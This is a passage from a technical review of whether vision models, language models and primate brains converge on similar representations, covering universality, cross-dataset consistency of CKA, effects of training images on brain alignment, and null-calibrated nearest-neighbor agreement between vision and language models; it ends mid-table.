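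A similar relation held for human judgments. In a dataset of more than 4.5 million choices, people saw three pictures at a time and chose the one least like the other two. The correlation between a model's universality and its success in predicting these choices was 0.76, or 0.58 after adjusting for category grouping. The more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42 percent of the choices and the other half 37 percent, where guessing would give 33 percent.

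The macaque result is more informative than the human one. The monkeys didn't learn from web photographs or human labels, so shared training samples can't explain why their brain activity matches the shared dimensions. Human judgments are closer to the models' training data, because people chose what to photograph and which categories to label. The relation with human judgments also appeared among untrained models, so some of it doesn't depend on learning.

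Both correlations are calculated across very different models, though, and the weak models could account for much of each correlation. The Taskonomy networks have low universality, and if they also predict IT activity poorly, they would raise the correlation even if universality and IT prediction were little related among the other models. Recalculating the correlation without the Taskonomy networks would show how much they contribute.

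Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models before and after extra training that made them agree better with human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from an average of 0.203 to 0.258. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across models. But in the extra training, each model imitated a teacher network that had been adjusted to match human judgments. Imitating any good vision model might raise universality, so the experiment needs a control with an unadjusted teacher.

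### Whether similarity carries over to other pictures

Mahner and colleagues' results are based mainly on photographs of everyday objects. When they switched to ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles, the ranking of the models stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.81). But ObjectNet also consists of everyday objects. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of pictures.

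They compared 64 vision models on 23 probe sets, including flowers, pets, aircraft, satellite images, tissue samples and retinal scans. For each probe set, they calculated CKA for every pair of models. Then, for each pair of probe sets, they correlated the two lists of CKA scores. They call this correlation the consistency of similarity.

Consistency is different from similarity. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on flowers, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on tissue samples. The models are much less alike on tissue samples, but the consistency is a perfect 1 because the pairs' scores differ from each other by the same amounts on both probe sets.

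Over all pairs of probe sets, the average consistency was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So if one pair of models is more alike than another pair on one probe set, it is usually more alike on others too. But the similarity scores themselves can change a lot between probe sets. Ciernik and colleagues found that some supervised models, which learn from labels, were very similar on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet. Results on aircraft and medical images agreed poorly with those on almost every other probe set. A single probe set therefore can't establish how alike two models are in general.

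The probe set also affects whether accurate models resemble each other. On datasets with one kind of subject, such as flowers or pets, Ciernik and colleagues found that two models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations, and they found no pairs that were accurate but very different. On ImageNet, many pairs were both accurate and dissimilar. They suggest that varied photographs offer more clues, such as the background, so models can succeed in more ways. They conclude that whether the Platonic representation hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. This supports limiting claims of convergence to the kinds of images tested.

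### Why the objective affects consistency

Ciernik and colleagues found that consistency depended more on the objective than on architecture or model size. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between supervised models and models trained on captioned pictures.

One proposed explanation is that labels and captions teach a model particular categories. Two models trained this way may agree on pictures that fit these categories and disagree on others. Self-supervised models have no fixed categories to depend on.

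Mahaut and Baroni (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*. They grouped pictures by simple visual properties, such as warm colors or rough texture, and measured how often a picture's ten nearest neighbors shared a property with it. In the early layers of all four models they studied, more than 48 percent of neighbors did, compared with about 15 percent by chance. In the late layers, the figure fell markedly in two classifiers, a transformer and a convolutional network, but stayed high in DINOv2, a self-supervised model, and in iGPT, which learns to predict the next pixel.

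The two classifiers behave alike despite their different architectures, which suggests that the objective is responsible. But both learned from ImageNet, and with only four models, training data or model size could also explain the difference.

Mahaut and Baroni also found that neighbors in DINOv2's late layers predicted neighbors in the supervised transformer better than the reverse. This resembles Umar and Laio's finding for linear and ReLU networks, and a plausible reason is again that one network kept information the other discarded.

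The high consistency of self-supervised models may also have a statistical explanation. Ciernik and colleagues point out that these models learn from very different tasks, so some pairs should be much more alike than others. A correlation tends to be higher when the values vary more. Suppose changing the probe set adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each CKA score. The expected consistency is 0.90 if the pairs' underlying similarities have a standard deviation of 0.15, but only 0.50 if they have a standard deviation of 0.05, even though the probe set adds the same amount of variation in both cases.

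This could also explain the low consistency of caption-trained models, which are all quite similar to one another. Ciernik and colleagues also compared one model at a time with each group. Consistency was again highest with self-supervised models, whatever the single model's objective, architecture or size. But this doesn't remove the problem, because the self-supervised group is just as varied in these comparisons.

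The objective is also hard to separate from the training data. Among the 64 models, only those trained with captions used the largest web collections, and none of the caption-trained models used ImageNet. All the models trained on ImageNet-21K were supervised. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Their finding that training data matter little applies to large and varied collections. When they compared four architectures trained on either ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scenes, the networks trained on scenes had more consistent similarities. But four networks form only six pairs, so each of these correlations is computed from only six values.

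### How the two studies fit together

Mahner and colleagues say the objective doesn't account for universality, while Ciernik and colleagues say it drives consistency. Both can be right, because universality measures how much a model has in common with the others on a particular probe set, and consistency measures whether the pattern of similarities between models stays the same across probe sets. Models could have a lot in common on every probe set and still have low consistency if all the pairs were about equally similar.

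Ciernik and colleagues' results on the level of similarity are more relevant to convergence. Models trained with captions were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture. When the researchers plotted the models by similarity, the models clustered by objective but not by architecture or size. Average universality can miss this kind of pattern. Models trained with captions are a small minority of Mahner and colleagues' 162 models, so they could closely resemble one another and still have ordinary or low average resemblance to the whole set. In the nine-model contrast, average universality was lower for CLIP than for SimCLR, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

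The objective therefore probably has more influence on which models resemble each other than Mahner and colleagues' null results suggest. The best evidence is the ranking within Taskonomy, where the models all trained on the same images. Ciernik and colleagues' clusters also support this, but they could also come from the training data, since the models trained with captions all learned from web collections.

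## Changing the training images and comparing networks with the brain

Nearly all the released vision models learned from photographs that people took and put on the web, and many learned from the same ones. Van Bree (2024), in *When neural network representations converge*, points out that brains are not trained on controlled datasets such as ImageNet, although they learn about the same world, including objects such as cats and trucks. If a network and a brain arrange pictures alike, as with Mahner and colleagues' macaques, shared training samples or labels are therefore very unlikely to be the reason.

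Researchers can also use brain data as a fixed reference, changing a network's training images and measuring whether its match with the data rises or falls.

### Scoring a network against a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood flow in small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at pictures. Many studies then predict each voxel's response from a weighted sum of a network's activations. If $X$ holds the activations and $Y$ the voxel responses, with one row per picture in each, the weights $W$ are those that minimize

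$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second keeps the weights small so that they don't fit noise. The *encoding score* is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to pictures left out of the fitting.

This score is less strict than CKA or RSA, because the regression can give some of the network's features more weight and leave others out. Suppose a voxel responds to a single feature, and two networks both store that feature along with an unrelated one. The voxel's feature has nine times the variance of the unrelated feature in the first network, and one ninth of its variance in the second. The regression predicts the voxel perfectly from either network, but the CKA between the two networks is only 0.22.

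### Objects, scenes and faces

Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ran an early test of the effect of training images in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*. They trained one convolutional design, a modified AlexNet, on six image sets. The objective used no labels and resembled MoCo's, but with five altered views of each photograph instead of two. The baseline set was ImageNet. The others were OpenImages (also objects), Places2 (scenes), VGGFace2 (faces), a mixture of objects, scenes and faces, and the same mixture with three times as many images per epoch.

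The brain data came from two fMRI experiments. In one, people saw eight items, each at five orientations. In the other, they saw 72 everyday inanimate objects. Konkle and Alvarez used RSA preceded by a regression step. For each voxel, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's activations and used it to predict responses to new items. They then correlated the distances between the predicted patterns with the distances between the measured ones.

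Changing the training images shifted this correlation by less than 0.044 on average, relative to the ImageNet network. Individual changes ranged from −0.202 to +0.040. The network trained only on faces was the outlier, matching the brain clearly worse in the middle and late parts of the object-recognition pathway, but only for the items at different orientations. For the 72 inanimate objects, it matched the last part of the pathway as well as the ImageNet network did.

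Konkle and Alvarez conclude that most natural images contain the relationships needed to capture these brain responses. The face network's result for inanimate objects only weakly supports this, because none of the networks did well on those objects. In the last part of the pathway, their original ImageNet networks explained only 32 percent of the variance not due to noise for inanimate objects, compared with 94 percent for the items at different orientations. The face network fell behind on the items at different orientations, where the original networks did well.

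They also tested a publicly released network that had learned from video recorded by head cameras on babies, which is closer to human visual experience than any collection of web photographs. It was no better than the other networks at capturing the responses to inanimate objects late in the pathway. This isn't a controlled comparison, because that network differs from theirs in more than its training data, but the result counts against the idea that more humanlike training data automatically produces a more humanlike representation.

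### Photographs, satellite images and cells

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, used a much wider range of training images than photographs of objects, scenes and faces. They trained eight variants of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, from scratch. Three of the variants have the same design, with 300 million parameters and 24 layers, and were trained for the same number of steps on 10 million images each. One was trained on "human-centric" images (web pictures, street views and ImageNet photographs), another on satellite images, and the third on fluorescence microscope images of cells.

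The fMRI recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each saw up to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Raugel and colleagues also used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and shows its timing much more precisely than fMRI does. Besides the encoding score, they computed a spatial score and a temporal score. The spatial score is high if deeper layers of the network best match regions farther from V1, and the temporal score is high if deeper layers best match later brain responses.

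Training raised all three scores on all three diets. The human-centric network finished highest on all of them, and its advantage appeared both in V1 and in a region of the frontal cortex. Raugel and colleagues plot the scores for each diet without listing the values, but they do give figures for size and training length:

| What varies | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| Before and after training, 7-billion-parameter variant | 0.03 and 0.09 |
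| 21 million parameters | 0.096 |
| 86 million parameters | 0.101 |
| 300 million parameters | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 0.107 |

The scores are low because they average over many voxels, including some that hardly respond to pictures. The best single voxel reached 0.45. Training accounts for most of the score. Making the network about 50 times larger adds only 0.011, mainly in regions higher than V1 and V2. The largest variant's score of 0.09 comes from a separate analysis. If it is comparable with the other scores, the gain from size does not continue beyond a billion parameters.

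The encoding score reached half of its final value after about 2 percent of training, or 800 million images. But the untrained network already scored 0.03 and the final score was 0.09, so at the halfway score of 0.045 the network had made only a quarter of its eventual gain. Frontal regions took much longer than V1 to reach their halfway point. A brief period of training may therefore be enough for a network to resemble early visual areas, but not later ones. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that brief training was enough for networks to resemble each other.

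The difference between the training sets is statistically clear (p < 0.001), though with one network per set, the test doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. The cause is less clear. Raugel and colleagues suggest that human brains have had no practice with satellite or cell images. They acknowledge that the advantage of the human-centric images could come from simple properties, such as natural colors and textures, or from higher-level content. They also acknowledge that the photographs shown in the scanner resemble the human-centric images more than those in the other two sets.

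Scanning people's brains while they look at satellite images would help explain why the human-centric network matches the brain best. If that network has learned what the brain has learned, it should still be the best match on those images. If it matches best only because the test pictures resemble its training pictures, the satellite network should do better on satellite images.

### Why diet matters more in some studies

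Konkle and Alvarez found that the choice of training images hardly matters, while Raugel and colleagues found that it does. Much of this disagreement is probably due to the range of images each study used. Scene photographs contain objects, people and a horizon, so they have much in common with ImageNet images. Satellite images have no horizon or faces, and microscope images differ even in their lighting. Even in Konkle and Alvarez's study, the narrowest set of training images had the largest effect.

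The studies also use different test pictures. Forty pictures of eight items, or 72 inanimate objects, can only reveal differences in how networks treat those items. Thousands of scenes contain many more distinctions that a network trained on satellite images might fail to make.

Flexible fitting could also hide the effects of the training images. Konkle and Alvarez found that regression dramatically improved how well untrained networks matched the brain, and they ask whether it allows too much freedom. If reweighting can make random features look brainlike, it can also compensate for poor training images. But Raugel and colleagues also used regression and still found a difference, so flexibility alone can't explain the conflicting results. It may be a bigger problem with a few dozen pictures, which constrain the weights less than thousands do.

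Other studies show how much the choice of measure matters. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares many vision models with human visual cortex and finds that models with different architectures, objectives and training data match it about equally well. With linear regression, the best models predict a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity does. Once networks reach this level, the measure can't distinguish good sets of training images from better ones.

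High scores also depend on fitting and testing with similar pictures. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) fitted a ResNet-50 to recordings from V4, an intermediate visual area, in three macaques viewing pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. The predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the recordings at 85 percent of sites for new pictures of this kind, but at only 38 percent for synthetic patterns with no recognizable objects. Regression weights fitted to the synthetic patterns did even worse on the natural pictures, predicting almost none of the sites well. A regression can evidently find a combination of features that predicts responses to one kind of picture even if the network and the brain don't have the same representation in general.

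Predicting brain activity better than chance is a low standard. Cichy and colleagues trained one network on smoothed noise with random labels, and it still predicted activity in V1 and IT. It failed to predict activity in the parietal cortex, a later part of the visual system, where their object-trained network succeeded.

Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested networks for 15 known properties of biological vision instead of using regression. For example, people confuse an image with its left-right mirror image more than with its upside-down one, so a network counts as brainlike on this property if its representations of the left-right pair are closer together. The study compared nine networks, made by training three designs separately on objects, scenes and faces. Some properties hardly depended on the training images, such as mirror confusion,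 which appeared in all nine networks. Others depended on them more, such as the Thatcher effect, a greater sensitivity to changes in upright faces than in inverted ones, which appeared only in networks trained on faces.

Across all 15 properties, Rajesh and colleagues found that architecture mattered more than training images or training method. Networks with similar architectures tended to cluster whether they had learned from objects or scenes, but the face-trained networks stood apart, as in Konkle and Alvarez's study. However, the study used released networks, and those trained on different images may also have been trained on different tasks. Raugel and colleagues similarly object that the released networks in this study and in earlier work by Conwell and colleagues differed in several factors at once.

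### Dimensions that networks share with people

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) measured which parts of a network's representation match the brain, which an overall brain score doesn't show. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, and gave each component two scores. A component's universality is the median correlation between its actual values and values predicted from another network's activations. Its brain similarity is the mean correlation when the predictions come from a person's fMRI responses instead. They used 872 photographs that all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen.

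This analysis predicts the network from brain data and scores each component separately, so having many features for a regression to choose from doesn't raise a network's score.

| Networks compared | Components | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | After adjusting for variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s, different random starts | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures, all trained on ImageNet classes | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
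| 9 ResNet-50s, different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most components scored near zero on both measures. A small number scored high on both, and very few matched the brain without also appearing in other networks. The third row bears most directly on the role of the objective. The tasks included classifying objects, recognizing rotations and solving jigsaw puzzles, and the components that persisted across these tasks were again the most brainlike.

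The correlations should be interpreted with care because the untrained networks have the highest one. Some components, such as one that follows overall brightness, are probably easy to predict from anything that responds to pictures. Other networks and brains will both predict these well, which produces a correlation without any learning. The adjustment in the last column removes only the part that comes from high-variance components being easier to predict. The brain similarity scores themselves are better evidence, and they were much higher for the most universal components of trained networks than for those of untrained networks.

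Chen and Bonner compared components from the layer before the output with a language model's embeddings of the photographs' captions. In the networks trained on different tasks, the RSA score was 0.37 for the 100 most universal components and 0.00 for the 100 least universal. In the untrained networks, the most universal components scored 0.05 and mostly followed coarse patterns of light and dark.

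When a trained network was reduced to its five or ten most universal components, its RSA similarity to the visual cortex stayed the same or rose slightly. This is partly because universal components tend to have high variance, and RSA, like CKA, gives more weight to the directions with the most variance.

Chen and Bonner point out that the networks in the three trained sets shared training images. Their universal components could therefore reflect those images, and only the components' match with the brain suggests otherwise. In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner compared released networks that had the same architecture and objective but were trained on different images, which covered objects, complex scenes, places and faces. These networks still shared some components, and the shared ones were again the most similar to the brain. The image sets resemble Konkle and Alvarez's, so these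 may be the same networks and not new evidence. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis with satellite or cell images, where shared components would be much more surprising.

Mahner and colleagues' correlation between universality and prediction of macaque IT supports the same conclusion, but it may depend heavily on a few weak models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* gives some reason to suspect this, because it reports that the Taskonomy networks, which also have low universality, consistently matched human visual cortex worse than all other models. By contrast, Chen and Bonner's correlation also appeared within each network, so differences between strong and weak models can't explain it.

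### Agreement between people

People's brains also develop separately, with different experiences, so one can ask whether networks match the brain where people match one another. In *Convergent Transformations of Visual Representation in Brains and Models*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) divided the cortex into regions and computed two RSA scores for each, one between pairs of people and one between people and vision models. The two scores rose together, and a power-law curve relating them explained 94 percent of the variation between regions ($R^2=0.94$). They conclude that brains and models converge on a common way of encoding natural scenes, driven by the structure of the world.

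Measurement noise could explain much of this fit. Let $r$ be the reliability of the measurements in a region. Comparing two people involves two noisy measurements, which multiplies the true similarity by $r$. Comparing a person with a model involves only one, which multiplies the true similarity by $\sqrt r$. If regions differed only in noise, the model score would be proportional to the square root of the score between people, which is a power law. We should therefore expect a close fit even if the models captured the same modest share of every region's representation.

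Noise can't be the full explanation, because language models given the photographs' captions did not follow the curve. They matched one area at the side of the brain but not early visual cortex, where people agreed most. Evidently, a reliable signal doesn't guarantee that every model will match it. Even so, we can infer little from the fit about how much vision models and people have in common.

*Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) comes closer to the experiments with disjoint training samples. It describes a separate JEPA network for each of four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, trained only on that person's brain responses to 9,000 photographs that none of the others saw. The method then aligns the networks without using any shared pictures and reserves the 1,000 photographs that everyone saw for evaluation. If separately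 trained networks can be aligned this way, they do not need common pictures or a common brain to have a similar structure.

This setup leaves several other causes of similarity in place. The photographs come from one collection, and the networks have the same objective. Their inputs are average responses in brain regions from one standard atlas, so the inputs correspond anatomically before any learning.

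### From brains back to networks

A match with the brain is only indirect evidence that networks resemble each other. Two signals can each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third and no correlation with one another, because each may capture a different part of it. Two networks trained on different images could likewise match the brain equally well through different features. Konkle and Alvarez found small differences in how well their networks matched the brain, but the networks could still differ greatly from one another. Mahner and colleagues did find that a face-trained network shared much less with other models than object-trained ones did. Chen and Bonner's method is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures each component's similarity to both other networks and the brain.

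The brain is also not fully independent of the training data, because people decide what to photograph, put it in the middle of the frame, hold the camera upright and choose which pictures to share. The web images in the human-centric diet came from public Instagram posts, according to an earlier version of Raugel and colleagues' study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025). Such pictures contain a lot of information about what people find worth looking at. A network could become more brainlike by learning these preferences, even where they don't correspond to any important structure in the world.

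Satellite images largely avoid this route, since no photographer framed them and Raugel and colleagues drew theirs at random from a randomly sampled collection. The satellite network matched the brain less well than the human-centric one, but its improvement during training is better evidence for structure that a network would learn from any natural images. It is still unclear how much of that structure the networks share, because Raugel and colleagues compared each of their three networks with the brain but not with the other two. Comparing the networks with one another would directly measure how training images affect convergence.

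## How closely vision models and language models agree

A vision model and a language model have less training data in common than two vision models trained on different images, because the language model never receives a picture. Their data may still overlap in content, since the language model's training text may describe the same pictures that the vision model learned from. Researchers can compare the two models using captioned pictures, by checking whether pictures that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model.

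### The 2024 measurement

Most later work starts from a measurement by Huh and colleagues. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from WIT, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, computed the mutual nearest-neighbor score with ten neighbors for every pair of layers, and kept the highest score. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of various sizes, including DINOv2, CLIP and classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K.

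Agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted web text. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP models agreed most, as one would expect of models that learn from captions, but their agreement fell after further training on ImageNet classes.

The highest scores were about 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared about 1.6 of their ten neighbors on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences. They also found that longer captions raised the score, so the captions may have partly limited the scores.

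### Agreement after null calibration

More capable language models tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties inflate raw similarity scores. Gröger and colleagues prove for an idealized case that, with a fixed number of probe inputs, CKA approaches 1 as two networks get wider, even if their true similarity is much lower. The rise in similarity that Huh and colleagues found could therefore be partly due to model size.

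Null calibration, the shuffling method that Gröger and colleagues propose, corrects for this. After a few hundred shuffles of the captions, they choose a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score. Perfect similarity still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. Suppose two wide models have a CKA of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50. The calibrated score is only 0.20. A neighbor score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 hardly changes, falling to 0.14.

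Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 WIT image-text pairs. The next table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability. Unbiased CKA uses a formula to correct for width. The Procrustes row covers only the DINOv2 models.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
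| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor score, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor score, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that convergence, meaning the growth of similarity with capability, largely disappears in the overall arrangement but remains in local neighborhoods. All 204 pairs were still significantly more alike than shuffled pairs on both kinds of measure. The loss of growth also varies by measure, with a moderate correlation of 0.45 remaining for linear CKA and none for unbiased CKA.

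Calibration shows whether a score exceeds chance, but not how fine the distinctions are that two models agree on. Their fineness depends on how close the nearest neighbors are.

### Why a fixed number of neighbors becomes a finer test

The ten nearest of 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1 percent. In such a small set, the nearest picture to a photograph of a car may be any other car, because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,024 WIT pairs as queries but looked for their neighbors in much larger sets, called galleries. The largest had 1 million pairs from WIT and 15 million from LAION, a collection of web pictures with captions.

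In a gallery of millions, both models find much closer matches. The average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbor in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 with 1,024 pictures to 0.91 with a million. For captions in OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. The vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car. Both are good matches, but they are different items, so the agreement score falls.

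Suppose two models agree only on categories. Both sort pictures into the same categories, each containing 1 percent of the gallery, but each model orders the pictures within a category at random.

| Gallery size | Others in the same category | Score with $k=10$ | Score with $k$ at 1 percent of the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

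With 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest neighbors are the whole category, so the models seem to agree perfectly. With a million, each model's ten nearest neighbors come from the 10,000 pictures in the category, and the models' sets rarely overlap. The representations are the same in every row, so agreement falls only because the larger set makes the test finer.

Koepke and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern. For DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, the score with ten neighbors fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. With one neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The score stayed stable when they set the number of neighbors, $k$, to 1 percent of the gallery, which is 150,000 neighbors at 15 million pairs.

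Scores on this measure don't always collapse in large galleries. With a single neighbor, two sizes of OpenLLaMA and two sizes of DINOv2 kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. These scores set a high standard for comparison, because the models in each pair share far more than a modality. DINOv2 and CLIP, which are trained differently, scored lower. But no same-modality pair lost more than about half its score as the gallery grew, while the cross-modal score with one neighbor fell about fiftyfold.

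Several checks support the result. The score still fell as the gallery grew when Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers again at each gallery size, and when they used larger models or other model families. They also had Gemini, which takes both images and text, write new captions of about 480 words for the million WIT pictures. Scores were higher with these captions but still fell as the gallery grew. Comparisons of video and audio models with a language model showed the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

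Another of their experiments shows that the neighbor score can also fall simply because several pictures share a caption. They started with one picture per caption and gradually added more. The score with ten neighbors fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA barely moved. In the vision model, a picture's nearest neighbors were now other pictures made for the same caption, while in the language model, a caption's neighbors had to be different captions. Large web galleries contain many pictures that would fit one short description, so this probably accounts for some of the main result too, but it is unlikely to account for all of it, since the score also fell with the detailed captions.

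The score still falls much more slowly than it would if the models agreed only on categories covering 1 percent of the pictures. The gallery grew almost 15,000-fold, and in the simple example, the score would have shrunk by the same factor. The actual score shrank about 17-fold, or roughly by half for every tenfold growth of the gallery. A score of 0.008 is also about 12,000 times the chance level for ten neighbors among 15 million.

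Agreement therefore seems to weaken gradually as distinctions get finer. But in the examples Koepke and colleagues show, most matches in the largest galleries are near-duplicates that their filter failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently. Without these near-duplicates, the remaining agreement would be smaller.

### What the calibrated neighbor score measures

Koepke and colleagues use these results to reinterpret the local similarity that survived null calibration. Gröger and colleagues measured it using ten neighbors among 1,024 pairs, so their "local" score tests agreement on the nearest 1 percent. On Koepke and colleagues' reading, this local similarity and the global trend that disappeared reflect the same coarse overlap.

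The first half of this argument seems right. Gröger and colleagues' test with pictures and captions doesn't depend on distinctions much finer than 1 percent, so it can't show that models agree on fine neighborhoods. But if both measures reflect the same overlap, it is unclear why the nearest-neighbor measure keeps its correlation with capability while CKA loses much of its own. A likely explanation is that "coarse" covers several levels of detail. CKA depends mostly on a few large directions of variation, such as the difference between living things and buildings. Agreement on the nearest 1 percent requires considerably finer distinctions. More capable language models could improve at this middle level without changing the broadest divisions.

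Gröger and colleagues tested whether models also agree on how close neighbors are, using a version of CKA that weights each pair of items by $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At $\sigma=0.1$, the similarity of most model pairs was indistinguishable from chance.

This test may be too narrow to show anything. If the vectors have length 1, as in the 2024 measurement, the cosine of 0.80 between a picture and its nearest neighbor corresponds to a squared distance of 0.4. The neighbor's weight is then about two billionths, so almost no pair would affect the result. At $\sigma=0.5$ the weight would be 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues did find agreement above chance at that setting. It is therefore still unclear whether models agree on local distances.

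### Broad categories and individual pictures

Koepke and colleagues examined the remaining agreement on ImageNet's validation photographs, whose class labels let them separate broad structure from detail. They used Gemini to describe each photograph at several lengths, from under 15 words to more than 1,000. They then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and calibrated the scores as Gröger and colleagues do.

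The next table gives the similarity between vision and language models as a share of the vision ceiling, which is the similarity between two good vision models on the same photographs. For the class averages, the share is the RSA between modalities (0.79) divided by the RSA of the least similar pair of vision models (0.94).

| Measure | What it mostly reflects | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|---|
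| CKA | The largest directions of variation | 83–92% |
| RSA between class averages | Which classes are alike | 84% |
| RSA within each class | Which pictures of one class are alike | 77–85% |
| RSA over all pictures | The order of all pairs | 51–58% |

CKA and overall RSA differ because they weight the directions of variation differently. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest directions of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the models' RSA was 0.75. Adding the other directions lowered it to 0.55. CKA changed by only 0.01, because the top three directions account for 80 percent of its weight, although they contain only about 30 percent of each model's variance.

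Adding the smaller directions lowered the RSA between two vision models, or between two language models, by at most 0.02, so these directions are not just noise. They contain structure on which models largely agree within a modality but not across modalities.

Koepke and colleagues say that the gap between modalities is largest for the finest structure. The table doesn't quite support this, because its finest comparison is between pictures within a class, and agreement there is closer to its ceiling than agreement over all pictures is to its own. This may be because the ceiling is lower within classes, if vision models also disagree more with each other about such details.

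Another part of the explanation may be that, with 1,000 equally large classes, about 99.9 percent of all pairs contain pictures from different classes. Overall RSA therefore mostly reflects how far a particular cat picture is from particular pictures in other classes, such as dogs and trucks. Averaging the pictures in each class removes what is peculiar to each picture, and agreement rises sharply. A vision model and a language model seem to agree on where cats belong relative to dogs and trucks, but much less on how the details of one cat picture, such as its background or the cat's pose, move it closer to other classes.

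These shares also depend on which vision models are used as the ceiling. RSA was about 0.95 between models of the same family but about 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. An RSA of 0.55 is 58 percent of 0.95 and 67 percent of 0.82. Vision models trained on entirely different pictures might agree even less, which would make the gap between modalities look smaller.

Longer captions raised cross-modal agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, while language models agreed closely with one another at every length. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities organize the same information differently. But agreement between language models shows only that they represent the captions alike, not that the captions contain the details DINOv2 uses to arrange pictures. A thousand words about a cat may still omit the exact texture of its fur or the angle of its head, so missing information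 could explain part of the gap.

### Whether stronger language models still agree more with vision

The growth with capability is important for the Platonic representation hypothesis, because it suggests that models are still converging. Koepke and colleagues tested whether it continues. They compared 55 language models with DINOv2, 19 of them from the 2024 study and 36 newer, again on the 1,024 original WIT pairs. They fitted a line to the older models and measured how well it predicted the scores of the newer ones:

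$$R^2_{\mathrm{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is a newer model's agreement with DINOv2, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar a$ is the newer models' average.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | $R^2$ for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | −0.58 |
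| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | −1.75 |

A negative value means the line predicts the newer models worse than their own average would. Koepke and colleagues conclude that agreement has leveled off for recent models on the four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The values were also negative for newer models that had no extra training after the initial text prediction, so such training is not the reason.

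However, a negative $R^2$ doesn't show that stronger models have stopped improving. Suppose the old line predicts scores of 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18 for three new models, and the real scores are 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15. The scores rise steadily with capability, with a correlation of 1, but $R^2$ is −6 because they rise more slowly than predicted. The smoothed curves that Koepke and colleagues fitted to calibrated CKA and RSA are better evidence for leveling off, because they flatten among the recent models.

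In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied that the growth persists if the captions are good enough. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, using ten neighbors among 1,024 pairs from each of several collections, and correlated the neighbor scores with accuracy on MMLU.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
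| CC3M: short, machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| WIT: short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
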